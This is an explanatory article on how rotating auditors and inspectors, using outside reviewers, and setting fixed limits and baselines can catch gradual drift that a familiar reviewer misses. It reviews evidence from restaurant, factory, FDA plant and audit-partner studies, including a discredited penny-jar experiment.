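# Fresh-eyes checks against gradual drift: auditor rotation, outside review, fixed limits and fixed baselines

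## Gradual drift and why a familiar reviewer can miss it

Gradual drift is a slow worsening in steps too small to look alarming when each is compared with the one before. For example, a company values its unsold stock a little more generously each year, or a factory's cleaning routine gets a few minutes shorter every season. Most organisations give somebody the job of noticing such changes, often an auditor or an inspector. That person may have reviewed the same work for years and accepted every earlier step. A fresh-eyes check gives the work to a reviewer, or compares it with a standard, that the work's recent history has not influenced.

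There are four main kinds of fresh-eyes check. An organisation can change the reviewer, so that a different person or firm takes over after a set time. It can add an outside reviewer, meaning someone who did not do the work, does not report to those who did and did not approve it earlier. It can set a limit in advance, usually called a bright line, and state what action follows when the work crosses it. Or it can keep a fixed baseline, so that the reviewer measures total change from the same reference point and not only the latest step. The last two can keep the same reviewer but change what that person compares the work with.

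Tenure is the length of time a reviewer has served the same client. It builds familiarity, or knowledge of a particular client or system, which helps the reviewer find errors but may also dull their attention. Replacing the reviewer means losing that knowledge. For example, an auditor in their eighth year knows which warehouse always miscounts its stock, while a new auditor has to find that out and may sign one or two sets of accounts first.

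### Who does what in a company audit

Financial auditing supplies most of the evidence on these checks. A company's managers draw up its accounts, and US law requires every company with publicly traded shares to have them audited by an independent firm, which the company pays (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*). A lead partner at the audit firm runs the work, decides which doubts to press, and takes responsibility for the opinion on whether the accounts follow accepted accounting rules. Before the firm issues that opinion, a second partner at the firm who is not on the audit team reviews the team's main judgements. The US regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.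 The Act also requires the lead partner to hand over after five years, though the audit firm may stay. This is called partner rotation. Audit firm rotation requires the company to change its audit firm after a set number of years. Auditors and those who check their work look for misstatements, which are errors in published accounts, whether honest or deliberate. A restatement is the later public correction. Enron's restatement cut its reported profits by $650 million, and Waste Management, another client of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years.

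### Five causes of missed drift

A reviewer with last year's file open will naturally ask what has changed since then. Suppose the reviewer queries any estimate that has risen by more than 5 percent since last year without a good reason, and a client's estimate rises by 4 percent a year. The reviewer never queries it, and after ten years it is 48 percent above where it began. The reviewer applies the rule faithfully every year, but the reference point rises along with the estimate. People seem to judge conduct in much the same way. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, draw on what the psychologists Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick called the induction mechanism, in which people use past actions as the benchmark for new ones, so that anything only slightly different from what they accepted before seems acceptable too.

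Sometimes the reviewer sees the problem but has a reason to keep quiet, because admitting it now would expose an earlier approval. Corona and Randhawa (2010), in *The Auditor's Slippery Slope*, built a mathematical model of an auditor who cares only about reputation. The auditor and a company's manager deal with each other over two periods, while the market for audit services watches and forms a view of the auditor. Under certain conditions, the auditor's concern for reputation leads it to misreport.

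An auditor who missed a misstatement once may have a reason to conceal it later. Suppose a manager misstates the accounts in the first period, and the auditor misses the misstatement and signs. In the second period the auditor discovers it. The market would now learn from an honest report both that the accounts are wrong and that this auditor approved wrong accounts a year earlier. An auditor whose only asset is a good reputation may therefore prefer to sign again. A manager who foresees this has more reason to get the first misstatement past the auditor, because afterward they will both have an interest in keeping quiet. This can happen without a bribe, and even if the auditor isn't afraid of losing the client.

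A rough calculation, much simpler than the paper's game, shows why an auditor might stay silent. Let C be the reputation the auditor loses by admitting the problem now, D the larger loss if somebody else uncovers it later, and p the chance that somebody does. Silence appears to be the better choice whenever p × D is smaller than C. If C is 10 units, D is 30 and p is one in five, the auditor loses 6 units on average by staying silent and 10 by admitting the problem. Each further set of accounts the auditor signs is likely to raise both C and D, so speaking up doesn't get easier with time. For a successor who signed none of the earlier accounts, C is zero, and reporting the problem may even earn some credit.

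A model like this shows that the incentive can exist but doesn't measure how many auditors give in to it. Real auditors also worry about lawsuits and inspections, which raise p and D and so favour honesty.

A reviewer may stand by an earlier approval even when no reputation is at stake. In *Gradual escalation*, Hartson and Sherman (2012) gave 118 students a story in eleven parts about a date that gradually escalates to rape. One group rated how appropriate the man's behaviour was after each part, while the other only read the story. Everyone then judged his guilt on a seven-point scale. Women who had rated each part gave an average of 5.06, against 5.52 for women who had only read. Among men, rating each part made no reliable difference (5.26 against 5.09), and the contrast between the sexes only just reached statistical significance. This is weak evidence for any claim about auditors. Still,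 the design isolates a factor that the model of reputation leaves out, because both groups read the same story and only one had recorded its approval of the early steps. The students had no careers to protect, so if the effect is real, some reviewers who stand by an old approval are sincere.

Reviewers also become less attentive after seeing many similar cases. This is called habituation, and researchers have measured it among working inspectors. A reviewer who has opened the same kind of file two hundred times and found nothing comes to expect nothing, reads faster and asks for fewer documents. Habituation hides sudden faults as well as slow ones, so a reviewer who has stopped looking closely may miss even a figure that has jumped by half, which a reviewer who compares everything with last year would notice.

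A reviewer who depends on the client's fee is also under financial pressure. An audit firm that issues a damaging opinion risks displeasing the managers whose company pays it. Moore and colleagues think it too harsh to assume that auditors knowingly sell their judgement. They argue that most professionals are unaware of the gradual build-up of pressures on them to slant their conclusions, a process they call moral seduction. On this account, the reviewer drifts alongside the client. The firm may also stand to lose more than the audit fee. In 2000 the American securities regulator proposed to ban audit firms from selling their audit clients a list of other services, but after heavy lobbying by the large firms it settled for requiring companies to disclose what they pay. Moore and colleagues base their case on general research into self-serving judgement and on the history of the scandals,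 and they do not measure how far any auditor's standards slipped. Still, a conflicted reviewer can accept small steps more easily than a sudden, flagrant breach, because each small step leaves room for a respectable argument in its favour. Changing who pays the reviewer can also change what the reviewer reports.

The fifth cause is that the client learns what the reviewer looks for. If an auditor asks every year for all invoices above $50,000, the accounts department soon knows that nobody will read an invoice for $49,000. Some clients exploit this deliberately. In others, staff innocently fix whatever the reviewer raised last time and take less care over what the reviewer never checks, so faults build up there over the years. Even an alert, independent and strict reviewer may then see a sample that no longer resembles the whole.

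### Experiments on gradual change

This leaves open whether gradual change in itself makes people accept what they would otherwise refuse. Gino and Bazerman tested that question in four laboratory studies. Bazerman no longer stands behind the paper, for reasons given below, but its design is worth knowing because other researchers have built on it and because it is a clear way to pose the problem.

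Participants looked at photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the contents underneath. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount. The jar held about $10 in all 16 rounds. In the abrupt condition, the estimates stayed at about $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14 in round 11. In the gradual condition, they rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups judged identical estimates, all about 40 percent too high, and the experimenters compared how often each group signed.

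| Study | Participants | How approvers earned money | Approved, gradual | Approved, abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | 4 percent of each estimate approved, with a risk of a penalty | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | As in study 1 | 43% | 12% |
| 3, paid by result | 73 | As in study 1 | 56% | 32% |
| 3, flat fee | 75 | A fixed sum, whatever they decided | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | $1 for each correct judgement | 19% | 3% |

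The payment scheme in the first study copied an auditor's conflict of interest. A computer checked one estimate in ten, and participants lost $5 if they had approved a figure outside the 10 percent range. A participant who knew that a $14 estimate was inflated still came out slightly ahead by approving it, earning 56 cents against an average penalty of 50 cents. High approval could therefore mean that people failed to notice the inflation or that they did not mind it. In the later studies, which were meant to separate these explanations, participants received a flat fee or a reward for accuracy. Approval fell in both conditions, but the gap between them remained.

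In the second study, participants also made their own estimates in the last four rounds, and earned money only if they came within 10 percent. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23. This suggests that the gradual rise shifted people's beliefs by about a dollar, much less than the $4 of inflation that many of them had just approved. Approval also changed over time in the abrupt group. In the first study, only 3 percent of that group signed in the round of the jump, but 37 percent signed five rounds later. Participants who compared each estimate with the previous one would produce this pattern, because by then the previous estimate was also $14. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have adapted, or may have begun to doubt their own judgement.

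Nobody can now check these results against the data. After a scandal over Francesca Gino's research, a website called Many Co-Authors let people who had published with her record who collected the data for each joint paper and who still has them. According to the entry for the penny-jar paper, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, her co-author never had access to the raw data, and the data needed to reproduce the results are not available. The Atlantic reported in November 2024 that a Harvard Business School investigation had found Gino responsible for research misconduct in four other papers, and that she has consistently denied any wrongdoing.

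On 25 February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it had not confirmed the original results, and that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He did not say which study was replicated or give the number of participants or the approval rates, so it is unclear whether the gap between the gradual and abrupt conditions vanished or only shrank. The paper also contains a statistical error. For the second study it reports a significance test on 200 judgements, though 74 people over two rounds make 148, and the reported value is the one that results from entering the two percentages as if they were counts out of 100. Correcting the error would not overturn the finding, but without the data nobody can say how the error came about.

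Evidence from working professionals does not support the claim either. *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) varied whether an opportunity to misreport earnings followed a series of minor indiscretions, and what tone the chief financial officer set. Executives were willing to misreport under a chief who was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not there had been a build-up. Auditors who evaluated the executives' decisions under the same conditions did not react to the build-up. They rated the risk of fraud higher when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, although that tone had not helped lead executives from minor indiscretions to misreporting.

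The auditors saw neither more nor less risk after a gradual build-up than without one. The result therefore doesn't support the idea that small steps lull a reviewer, or the idea that experienced auditors treat a trail of small liberties as a warning. The second point is more useful to anyone designing a check, because it suggests that professional experience alone does not make a reviewer alarmed by a gradual build-up. The null result could also mean that participants found the scenario too faint to matter. And because auditors in an experiment have not spent years approving the earlier steps, the study is evidence of how they weigh a history of small steps, but offers hardly any evidence of how they would treat a history they had approved themselves.

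The idea that gradual change by itself keeps a reviewer from noticing a problem is therefore plausible but unproven. Some of the case for fresh-eyes checks does not depend on it. A rule that compares each year only with the year before will let a 4 percent annual rise continue indefinitely, and an auditor who would be embarrassed by an earlier approval has a motive to overlook a problem even after noticing it.

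### Matching the check to the cause

Each check addresses only some of the causes. The entries below are inferred from how those causes work, and field results may show that they need correcting.

| Why the reviewer misses drift | Change the reviewer | Add an outside reviewer | Set a bright line | Keep a fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with last time | Partly: a newcomer may start from last year's file | Partly: depends on whether last year's file comes too | Yes | Yes |
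| Would expose an earlier approval | Yes, if the newcomer's firm did not give the approval | Yes | Partly: the reviewer may still shade the measurement | Partly: total change shows, but the reviewer may explain it away |
| Pays less attention after many similar cases | Yes, until the newcomer habituates | Yes, if the outsider comes seldom | Yes, if the measurement is automatic | Partly: somebody still has to look |
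| Depends on the client's fee | Little: the newcomer usually depends on the same client | Yes, if someone other than the client pays | Partly: less room for judgement | Little |
| Faces a client who knows the routine | Yes, if the methods change as well | Yes, if the outsider uses other methods | No: the client can learn the limit too | Partly: the client can tend whatever the baseline measures |

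Partner rotation is a weaker remedy than the column on changing the reviewer might suggest. A new lead partner brings fresh attention and has no earlier sign-offs of their own to defend, but still works for the firm that signed the earlier audits and receives the client's fee. The entry for bright lines has a little experimental support. In a further study, Hartson and Sherman found signs that prompting readers to see behaviour as falling into distinct categories, rather than varying by degree, counteracted the leniency that came from earlier approvals. A bright line requires a similar categorical judgement about whether the work is over the limit.

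Someone judging an existing arrangement will seldom know which cause is at work, but two simple tests can narrow it down. The first is to take a case that the reviewer queried some years ago, remove the name and date, and resubmit it among current cases. If the reviewer now lets it pass, either the standard has moved or attention has fallen. The second test, planting a case with one sudden, gross error, helps to separate these two causes, because a reviewer with a lowered standard will probably still catch the error and an inattentive one may not.

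If the reviewer objects to the old case as before, the standard has held, and the problem more likely lies in the dealings with a particular client. The other test is more useful here. A second competent person judges a current case without knowing the client, last year's figures or the reviewer's verdict. If this person objects to a case the reviewer passed, the reviewer can then judge a disguised version of it. A reviewer who objects to the disguised version is responding to the relationship, and the age of the fault suggests which part of it. A reviewer protecting old approvals may report a fault that began this year but will be reluctant to report one that runs back into accounts already signed. If the worry is about the fee, the reviewer has reason to go easy on both. If the second person follows the usual procedure and also passes the case, but an examination by another method reveals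 a fault, the client has probably learned the procedure.

Either test needs more than one case, because two careful people will sometimes disagree by chance. A long-serving reviewer may also recognise even a well-disguised old file. The tests are easiest to run on something small, such as a single contract or valuation, because a large company's full accounts would be very hard to disguise from their long-time auditor.

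## Sending a different inspector

Researchers can test the value of a new reviewer more directly in inspections than in company audits, where the same lead auditor may stay for years. Several inspectors visit the same restaurant or factory in turn and apply the same rules, so researchers can compare what new and returning inspectors report there.

### Restaurant inspections in Florida

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied Florida's restaurant inspection records from July 2003 to March 2010. Their final sample covers 426,831 unannounced inspections of 60,976 restaurants by 358 inspectors. The inspection form has 55 items in three categories: critical violations (such as unsafe wiring), risk factors (such as food at the wrong temperature) and non-critical violations (such as dirty floors). Inspectors found an average of 7.9 violations per inspection. In 27 percent of inspections,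 the inspector had no earlier recorded visit to the restaurant. A restaurant typically had the same inspector three or four times before a new one came.

New inspectors reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27 percent more than the 7.38 that returning inspectors reported. The last column below shows how much more a new inspector reports than one on a second visit, after Jin and Lee adjust for each inspector's strictness.

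| Type of violation | Returning inspector | New inspector | Raw gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.47 | 2.01 | 37% | 17.5% |
| Risk factor | 2.36 | 3.05 | 29% | 14.6% |
| Non-critical | 3.54 | 4.31 | 22% | 12.7% |

The number of violations reported jumps when a new inspector arrives, drops when the same person returns, and then hardly changes. Jin and Lee estimate that an inspector reports 0.29 fewer critical violations on the second visit than on the first, but only 0.013 fewer on the third than on the second. Visits were about six months apart. Most of the benefit of a new inspector is therefore gone by the second visit. This looks more like someone who has learned the place and goes straight to the known trouble spots than like attention wearing down over years.

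The same estimates can be used to check for gradual drift. If restaurants slowly got worse under an inspector who had stopped noticing problems, a newcomer should find more violations the longer the previous inspector had served. In the raw figures, newcomers reported an average of 2.20 critical violations where the previous inspector had made ten or more visits, and 1.96 where there had been three or fewer. But the difference nearly disappears once Jin and Lee allow for differences between restaurants, inspectors and months. Their estimates imply that a newcomer reports only about 0.02 more critical violations after ten visits by one inspector than after a single visit. Familiar inspectors seem to overlook things, but the kitchens don't seem to deteriorate steadily as a result. Kitchens may be a special case, because staff clean them every day, whereas an inflated estimate in a company's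 accounts carries over from one year to the next.

### Separating attention from strictness

Jin and Lee consider two main reasons for the gap. A returning inspector may pay less attention and concentrate on the places where they found problems last time. Or inspectors may look for different things, and restaurants, like audit clients, may learn what their usual inspector checks. An owner who scrubs the bathroom for the usual inspector may be unprepared for a new one who checks temperatures.

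To tell these apart, they estimate each inspector's strictness in each category from that person's whole record, across all restaurants. In simplified form, their model is:

log(expected violations) = N + S + h × (S − P) + other factors

S is the strictness of today's inspector and P that of the previous one. N applies only when today's inspector is new to the restaurant. The term h × (S − P) captures tailoring. An owner who prepared for a lenient inspector but gets a strict one will have more violations than the new inspector's strictness alone would produce. When the same inspector returns, S equals P and the term is zero. The other factors include the restaurant, the month, the time of day and whether the inspector used a hand-held checklist.

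If a newcomer is exactly as strict as the previous inspector, S − P is again zero, so neither strictness nor tailoring to it can explain a higher count. Any remaining gap goes into N, which Jin and Lee interpret as attention. With a small allowance for the length of the previous inspector's relationship with the restaurant, this gap is 13 to 18 percent, or roughly half to two-thirds of the raw gap. Tailoring explains little on this measure. When a newcomer is 65 percent stricter than the predecessor, the owner's misdirected preparation adds only 1.9 percent to critical violations and nothing detectable to risk factors. For non-critical violations, the effect is slightly negative.

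N is what remains after the other explanations, so it may include more than attention. The three categories are broad, and an owner could tailor within one of them, for example by keeping the floors clean for an inspector who never looks at the cutting boards. Jin and Lee therefore repeated the analysis for four frequently cited items. Newcomers still reported more on each, by between 3.8 and 16.7 percent. The lowest figure was for the cleanliness of surfaces that touch food, where the gap was less than a third of the gap for the whole category, so tailoring may matter more than the main estimate suggests. Lasting improvement is a less likely explanation, because a restaurant that had fixed its problems after the first visit should also look better to the next newcomer, yet the count jumps again.

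### Ruling out capture and selective assignment

Inspectors might also go easy on owners they have come to know, or even take bribes, which economists call regulatory capture. Jin and Lee argue against this explanation but do not test it directly. Only 1.6 percent of regular inspections lead to a fine, and the average fine is $861, so the expected fine is about $14 an inspection. A separate branch of the agency sets the amount, and the restaurant can appeal. An owner willing to pay a bribe would also have reason to offer it on the first visit. These are good arguments against bribery but weaker ones against friendliness, because an inspector who dislikes writing up a familiar owner may go easy without being paid. Some of what Jin and Lee attribute to attention could be inspectors choosing not to report violations they noticed.

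Another possible explanation is that the state deliberately sends new inspectors to dirty restaurants. Jin and Lee first checked whether a bad report made a change of inspector more likely. Ten extra violations at the last inspection lowered the chance of a new inspector by about 1.4 percentage points, the opposite of what we would expect if the state were doing this, although extra critical violations raised the chance slightly.

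Jin and Lee then looked for changes of inspector that didn't depend on how clean a restaurant was. Inspectors mostly work near their homes, so when one retires or the agency hires another, restaurants in that area get a new inspector. Using only the changes that recent retirements and hirings could predict, they found that newcomers reported 0.27 more critical violations, almost exactly the main estimate. Newcomers also reported 1.14 more non-critical violations, nearly three times the main estimate, so the size of that effect is less certain than its direction. In a last check, they matched inspections that had been about equally likely to be done by a newcomer, and newcomers again reported more violations.

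### Random assignment or training to one standard

An agency could respond by reassigning inspectors or by training them all to the same standard. Jin and Lee used their model to simulate both. To simulate reassignment, they randomly drew an inspector for each visit from those working in the district, keeping everyone's workload about the same. This raised the share of visits by newcomers from 27 percent to more than 80 percent. To simulate training, they kept the actual assignments and made every inspector as strict as the average one, then as strict as the strictest.

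| Violations per inspection | Actual | Random assignment | All as strict as the average | All as strict as the strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 1.62 | 1.90 | 1.49 | 5.02 |
| Risk factor | 2.54 | 2.92 | 2.53 | 8.81 |
| Non-critical | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.50 | 9.38 |

Assigning inspectors at random increases reported violations by 11 to 18 percent, mostly because inspectors who are new to a restaurant pay more attention. Training all inspectors to the average standard slightly reduces the count, though it would make restaurants' reports easier to compare. Training them all to match the strictest inspector adds 12 to 17 times as many violations as random assignment. Jin and Lee conclude that, for an agency that wants to detect as many violations as possible, the two policies are equally good value if this training costs about 12 to 17 times as much as random assignment.

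That ratio probably makes training look better than it is. The strictest of 358 inspectors is an extreme case, and chance may have inflated the estimate of that inspector's strictness. For critical violations, only 22 inspectors differed reliably from the one Jin and Lee used as a benchmark. The simulation also doesn't show that any course could make a typical inspector as strict as the strictest one. The gain from random assignment could also shrink in practice. Owners who expect an unfamiliar inspector every time have reason to prepare for everything, which would be good for diners but would leave fewer violations to find. Inspectors would also travel further and so complete fewer visits a year.

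### Factory audits

Returning auditors made less difference in private factory audits. Many companies that buy from overseas factories hire auditors to check whether the factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all carried out by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4 percent fewer violations, or 6.2 against an average of 6.5.

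The estimate adjusts for the number of earlier audits because factories fix some of what auditors find. A factory's second audit turned up about 0.9 fewer violations than its first, and its fourth about 2.8 fewer. Without this adjustment, some of the improvement would look like laxity in returning auditors. But the 4 percent figure falls to just under 3 percent, and could be due to chance, when Short and colleagues either look only at teams of two or more or leave out each factory's first audit.

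The effect may be smaller than in Florida for at least two reasons. Short and colleagues counted only violations that auditors interpret the same way everywhere, such as a locked emergency exit, so a familiar auditor had less room to be lenient. They also classed a whole team as familiar if even one member had been to the site before.

Other features of an audit mattered at least as much. The model predicts 6.14 violations when the longest-serving team member has been with the auditing company for two years and 6.71 at seven years, by which point the gain has levelled off. Each extra auditing-skills course taken by the team's most highly trained member was associated with 0.14 more violations, so teams reported about one more when that member had taken nine courses rather than two. A graduate degree made no reliable difference. Mixed-gender teams reported 7 percent more violations than all-male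 teams.

Auditors also reported 8 percent fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did (5.9 versus 6.5). That is about twice the effect of a returning auditor. The buyer nearly always decided who paid, so the difference is probably not due to cleaner factories choosing to pay for their own audits. But the payer was not assigned at random, so other differences between the audits may have contributed. Still, the result gives a rough estimate of the effect of the financial pressure that Moore and colleagues described but did not measure. It suggests that a company worried about lenient audits should consider who pays the auditor as well as how often the auditor changes.

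### What a higher count can mean

A newcomer who reports more violations may have found faults that the last inspector missed. But the newcomer may also be stricter, writing up what a colleague would settle with a word of advice, or may not yet know which faults matter and so list everything. In Florida, inspectors with no more than 30 inspections behind them reported 18 to 27 percent more violations than others did. Jin and Lee suggest that their training was still fresh. According to older research on government inspectors cited by Short and colleagues, beginners go by the book because they lack the confidence to judge how serious a risk is. But the gap between new and returning inspectors in Florida was widest for critical violations, which one would not expect if newcomers were mainly adding trivial ones.

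Differences between individual inspectors can also outweigh the effect of a fresh look. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson examined more than 14,000 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of American drug plants over 14 years. Some investigators were 30 percent more likely than the median investigator to impose a sanction, and others were 20 percent less likely. A jump in violations after one change of inspector at one site is therefore poor evidence that the previous inspector had grown careless. An average over many changes is better evidence, and so is the age of a fault. If a new inspector finds a fire extinguisher whose certificate expired two years ago, last year's inspector could have found it too.

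Another way around the problem is to look at what happens after the inspection. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) linked 4,767 FDA inspections of American medical device plants between 2000 and 2006 to 2,863 later product recalls. Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the risk of a recall was 21 percent higher after the second visit and 57 percent higher after the third, whatever rating the investigator gave.

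The ratings also became less informative. According to Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* (2017), an edited university announcement, a good rating from a first-time investigator predicted a 31 percent lower risk of recall than a poor one, but ratings from investigators who had been there before did not predict recalls. Ball and colleagues report in an appendix that familiar investigators did not become noticeably less likely to give the most severe rating, although that estimate is imprecise. An agency that tracked only how often its investigators gave the worst rating could therefore miss the problem.

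Recalls are harder to manipulate than violation counts, but they aren't a pure measure of quality. Ball notes in The Conversation that companies issue nearly all medical product recalls voluntarily, so managers have considerable discretion. The FDA might also have sent familiar investigators to riskier plants. Plants making devices that need the strictest form of approval did tend to get familiar investigators, and Ball and colleagues allow for this in their estimates. But a plant's previous rating did not predict how familiar the next investigator would be. The link between familiarity and recalls also held for routine inspections alone, and after adjusting for lasting differences between investigators. These checks make it more likely that familiarity itself contributes to recalls, although only random assignment could establish whether it does.

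### Choosing who goes next

An inspector sent to a new site should already have experience of the job. In the factory audits, seven years' service was associated with about 0.6 more predicted violations than two years' service, while a returning team member was associated with 0.3 fewer. Replacing a returning veteran with a beginner could therefore leave the buyer worse off. Managers of factory auditors told Short and colleagues that auditors learn techniques through experience, such as how to detect child labour when no children are present on the day. However, earlier research has found more experienced government inspectors to be less strict, so long service doesn't guarantee a tougher report. Swapping experienced inspectors between sites keeps their skill and removes their familiarity with the site, though they will need time to learn the new one.

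For a team, the choice is whether to replace everybody or only one member. In *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement*, a study of offshore oil and gas platforms, Muehlenbachs and Cohen used the fact that flying conditions affect how many inspectors travel to a platform by helicopter. They found that an additional inspector led to more severe sanctions, as did the closure of an inspection office, which meant that inspectors had visited the same platform fewer times before. Neither this work nor the factory study compares replacing a whole team with replacing part of it. A sensible compromise is to change the person who decides what goes into the report and keep one colleague who knows the site. The newcomer should write down their own findings before the two discuss them, or they may adopt the colleague's view of what is normal there.

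An agency can change inspectors on a fixed schedule or choose them at random. A schedule guarantees the change, but a client who knows who is coming next can prepare for that person. Random choice makes this harder. It also gives every inspector a similar mix of sites over time, so the agency can see who is unusually strict or lenient. But in a small office, most inspectors will soon have seen the site. With five inspectors and a random draw for each visit, there is a one in five chance that the same person comes twice in a row. After six visits, the chance that the next inspector has never seen the site is only about 26 percent.

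The device-plant data give no sign that an inspector does harm by returning to a plant after a gap. The higher recall risk came from consecutive visits by the same investigator, which made up 73 percent of repeat visits. When an investigator had visited before but another had inspected the plant in between, the risk was about 40 percent lower. That is implausibly large as a benefit of returning, and it rests on only 423 inspections, so it may reflect something else about those plants. Ball still prefers never sending anyone back, which did better when the team compared the two policies. The team estimated that this would prevent about 100 recalls a year, roughly a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 per recall avoided. The estimate assumes that familiarity causes all of the extra risk.

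Never sending anyone back also takes a large staff. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported on researchers who urged the FDA to hire more drug plant inspectors, partly so that inspectors could rotate between plants. The GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, has tracked vacancies among the FDA's drug investigators and called for action to help the agency keep its experienced staff. An office with few qualified people can instead exclude whoever made the last visit and choose at random from the rest. With five inspectors, no one inspects a site twice in a row, and its staff can't tell which of the other four will come next.

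## Rotating the audit partner

A listed company can keep the same audit firm for decades, but most countries require a new partner to lead the audit every few years. Under the American rule, the lead partner and the reviewing partner must both leave after five consecutive years and stay away for another five. According to *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections* (Winn, 2014), other partners with a substantial say in the audit may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. American accountants adopted partner rotation in 1978 as a cheaper alternative to making companies change audit firms. Until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rule, the lead partner could serve for seven years and return after two.

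An international code of ethics for accountants also requires partner rotation. IESBA, the board that writes the code, proposed raising the cooling-off period for lead partners from two years to five and limiting what they may do for the client during that period. IFAC's *Overview of Code 2025 Volume 1* (2025) lists partner rotation under a section on long association with an audit client. The table shows how the rules for lead partners vary, as set out in *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025).

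| Where | Longest term (years) | Cooling-off period (years) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Canada | 5 | 5 |
| Australia | 5 | 2 at first, 3 from 2019, 5 from December 2023 |
| South Africa | 5 | 2 |
| European Union | 7 | 3 |
| New Zealand, under its version of the international code | 7 | 5 |

### Two ways rotation could help

A new partner has no earlier approvals to defend, although the audit firm still does. An outgoing partner who knows that a colleague will take over the file next year may also correct doubtful items first, because the handover raises the chance that someone will find them.

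Evidence from China fits both explanations. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), whose work Biswas and colleagues summarise, obtained finance ministry records of audit adjustments at listed companies from 2006 to 2010. An audit adjustment is a correction that the auditor gets the client to make before publishing its accounts. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the successor's first year. Clients trying bolder accounting on a new partner could also explain the first-year rise, but not the rise in the last year of a partner who knew them well.

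Another argument is that outgoing partners take less care. Harvey Pitt, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), made it at a hearing in 2012, deliberately assuming the worst about auditors. He said that a new partner doesn't yet know where the problems are and a partner about to lose the client no longer cares, so a five-year term may contain very little good auditing.

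Winn tested this in an experiment with experienced American auditors, who divided their time among several clients. Participants due to hand one client to another partner the following year planned less work for that client than participants who expected to keep it, and moved the time to a future client. They also gave a larger share of the remaining time to documentation and a smaller share to reviewing the financial statements and talking to managers. A high risk of inspection by the regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), offset the fall in effort. Rotation made no difference to the size of the corrections participants proposed. When Winn asked about outgoing partners in general, participants said such partners work slightly harder than usual.

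The Chinese records are better evidence of what partners do, because they come from real audits. But Chinese partners sign the audit report in their own names, while American partners were anonymous to investors when Winn ran the experiment. A Chinese partner therefore had more to lose if a successor found an old error.

### The largest American study

American audit firms did not have to disclose who led each audit until 2017, so researchers had to use small samples or guess when partners changed. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential PCAOB records instead. Their sample has 17,903 client-years (one company's audit for one year) from 2008 to 2014. It covers 3,333 clients of the six largest audit firms, and these clients made up about 85 percent of the value of the American stock market. The lead partner changed 3,852 times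 while the audit firm stayed the same, with 2,385 changes at the five-year limit and 1,467 earlier.

In simplified form, their main model is:

quality measure = b × T + client + year + years with the audit firm + other factors

T is the lead partner's year on the audit, from one to five, and b is the average change in the measure with each extra year. The client term removes lasting differences between companies, so the model compares each company with itself at different lengths of partner tenure. For the last three measures in the table, which cover far fewer audits, the model instead compares clients of the same audit firm in the same year.

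| Measure | Average | Change per extra year of tenure |
|---|---|---|
| Size of accruals, as a share of assets | 8.0% | −0.02 points |
| Accounts that later needed restating | 17.2% | −0.1 points |
| Restatement announced during the year | 5.9% | −0.5 points |
| Auditor flagged weak controls, among accounts later restated | 10.2% | −0.3 points |
| PCAOB inspectors found a deficiency, among audits they inspected | 34.2% | +0.6 points |
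| The audit firm's own inspectors found a deficiency, among audits they inspected | 26.1% | +0.1 points |

Accruals are the part of profit that a company has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash. Many depend on estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, so unusually large accruals may signal manipulation. They also vary for ordinary business reasons, so they measure audit quality only indirectly.

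Only the change in announced restatements is statistically reliable. It implies that an announcement is about two percentage points less likely in a partner's fifth year than in the first, a large difference given the 5.9 percent average. New partners therefore seem to uncover some old errors. But the share of accounts that later needed restating hardly changes with tenure, so audit quality doesn't appear to change either.

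Gipper and colleagues argue that their failure to find a decline is not simply due to too little data. This is convincing for accruals, because they could have detected a change as small as 0.07 percent of assets a year. The inspection results are less precise because PCAOB inspectors had examined only 1,560 of the audits. The margin of error does not rule out a rise of about two points a year, or roughly nine points between the first year and the fifth.

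The only hint of a decline is in major findings by the audit firms' own inspectors, which rose by 0.8 percentage points a year from an average of 8.8 percent. The increase falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and the researchers put little weight on it because the other measures show nothing similar.

### What rotation costs in hours and fees

Audit quality hardly changes, but the work involved does. The table compares each year of a partner's term with the third, using percentages converted from the study's estimates. The fee figures allow for hours worked.

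| Partner's year | Audit fee | Total audit hours | Lead partner's hours | All partners' hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4% | +2.3% | +3.3% | +3.5% |
| 2 | −0.4% | +1.0% | +1.6% | +0.6% |
| 4 | +0.8% | −0.5% | −4.4% | 0.0% |
| 5 | +0.7% | +0.4% | −15.4% | +2.5% |

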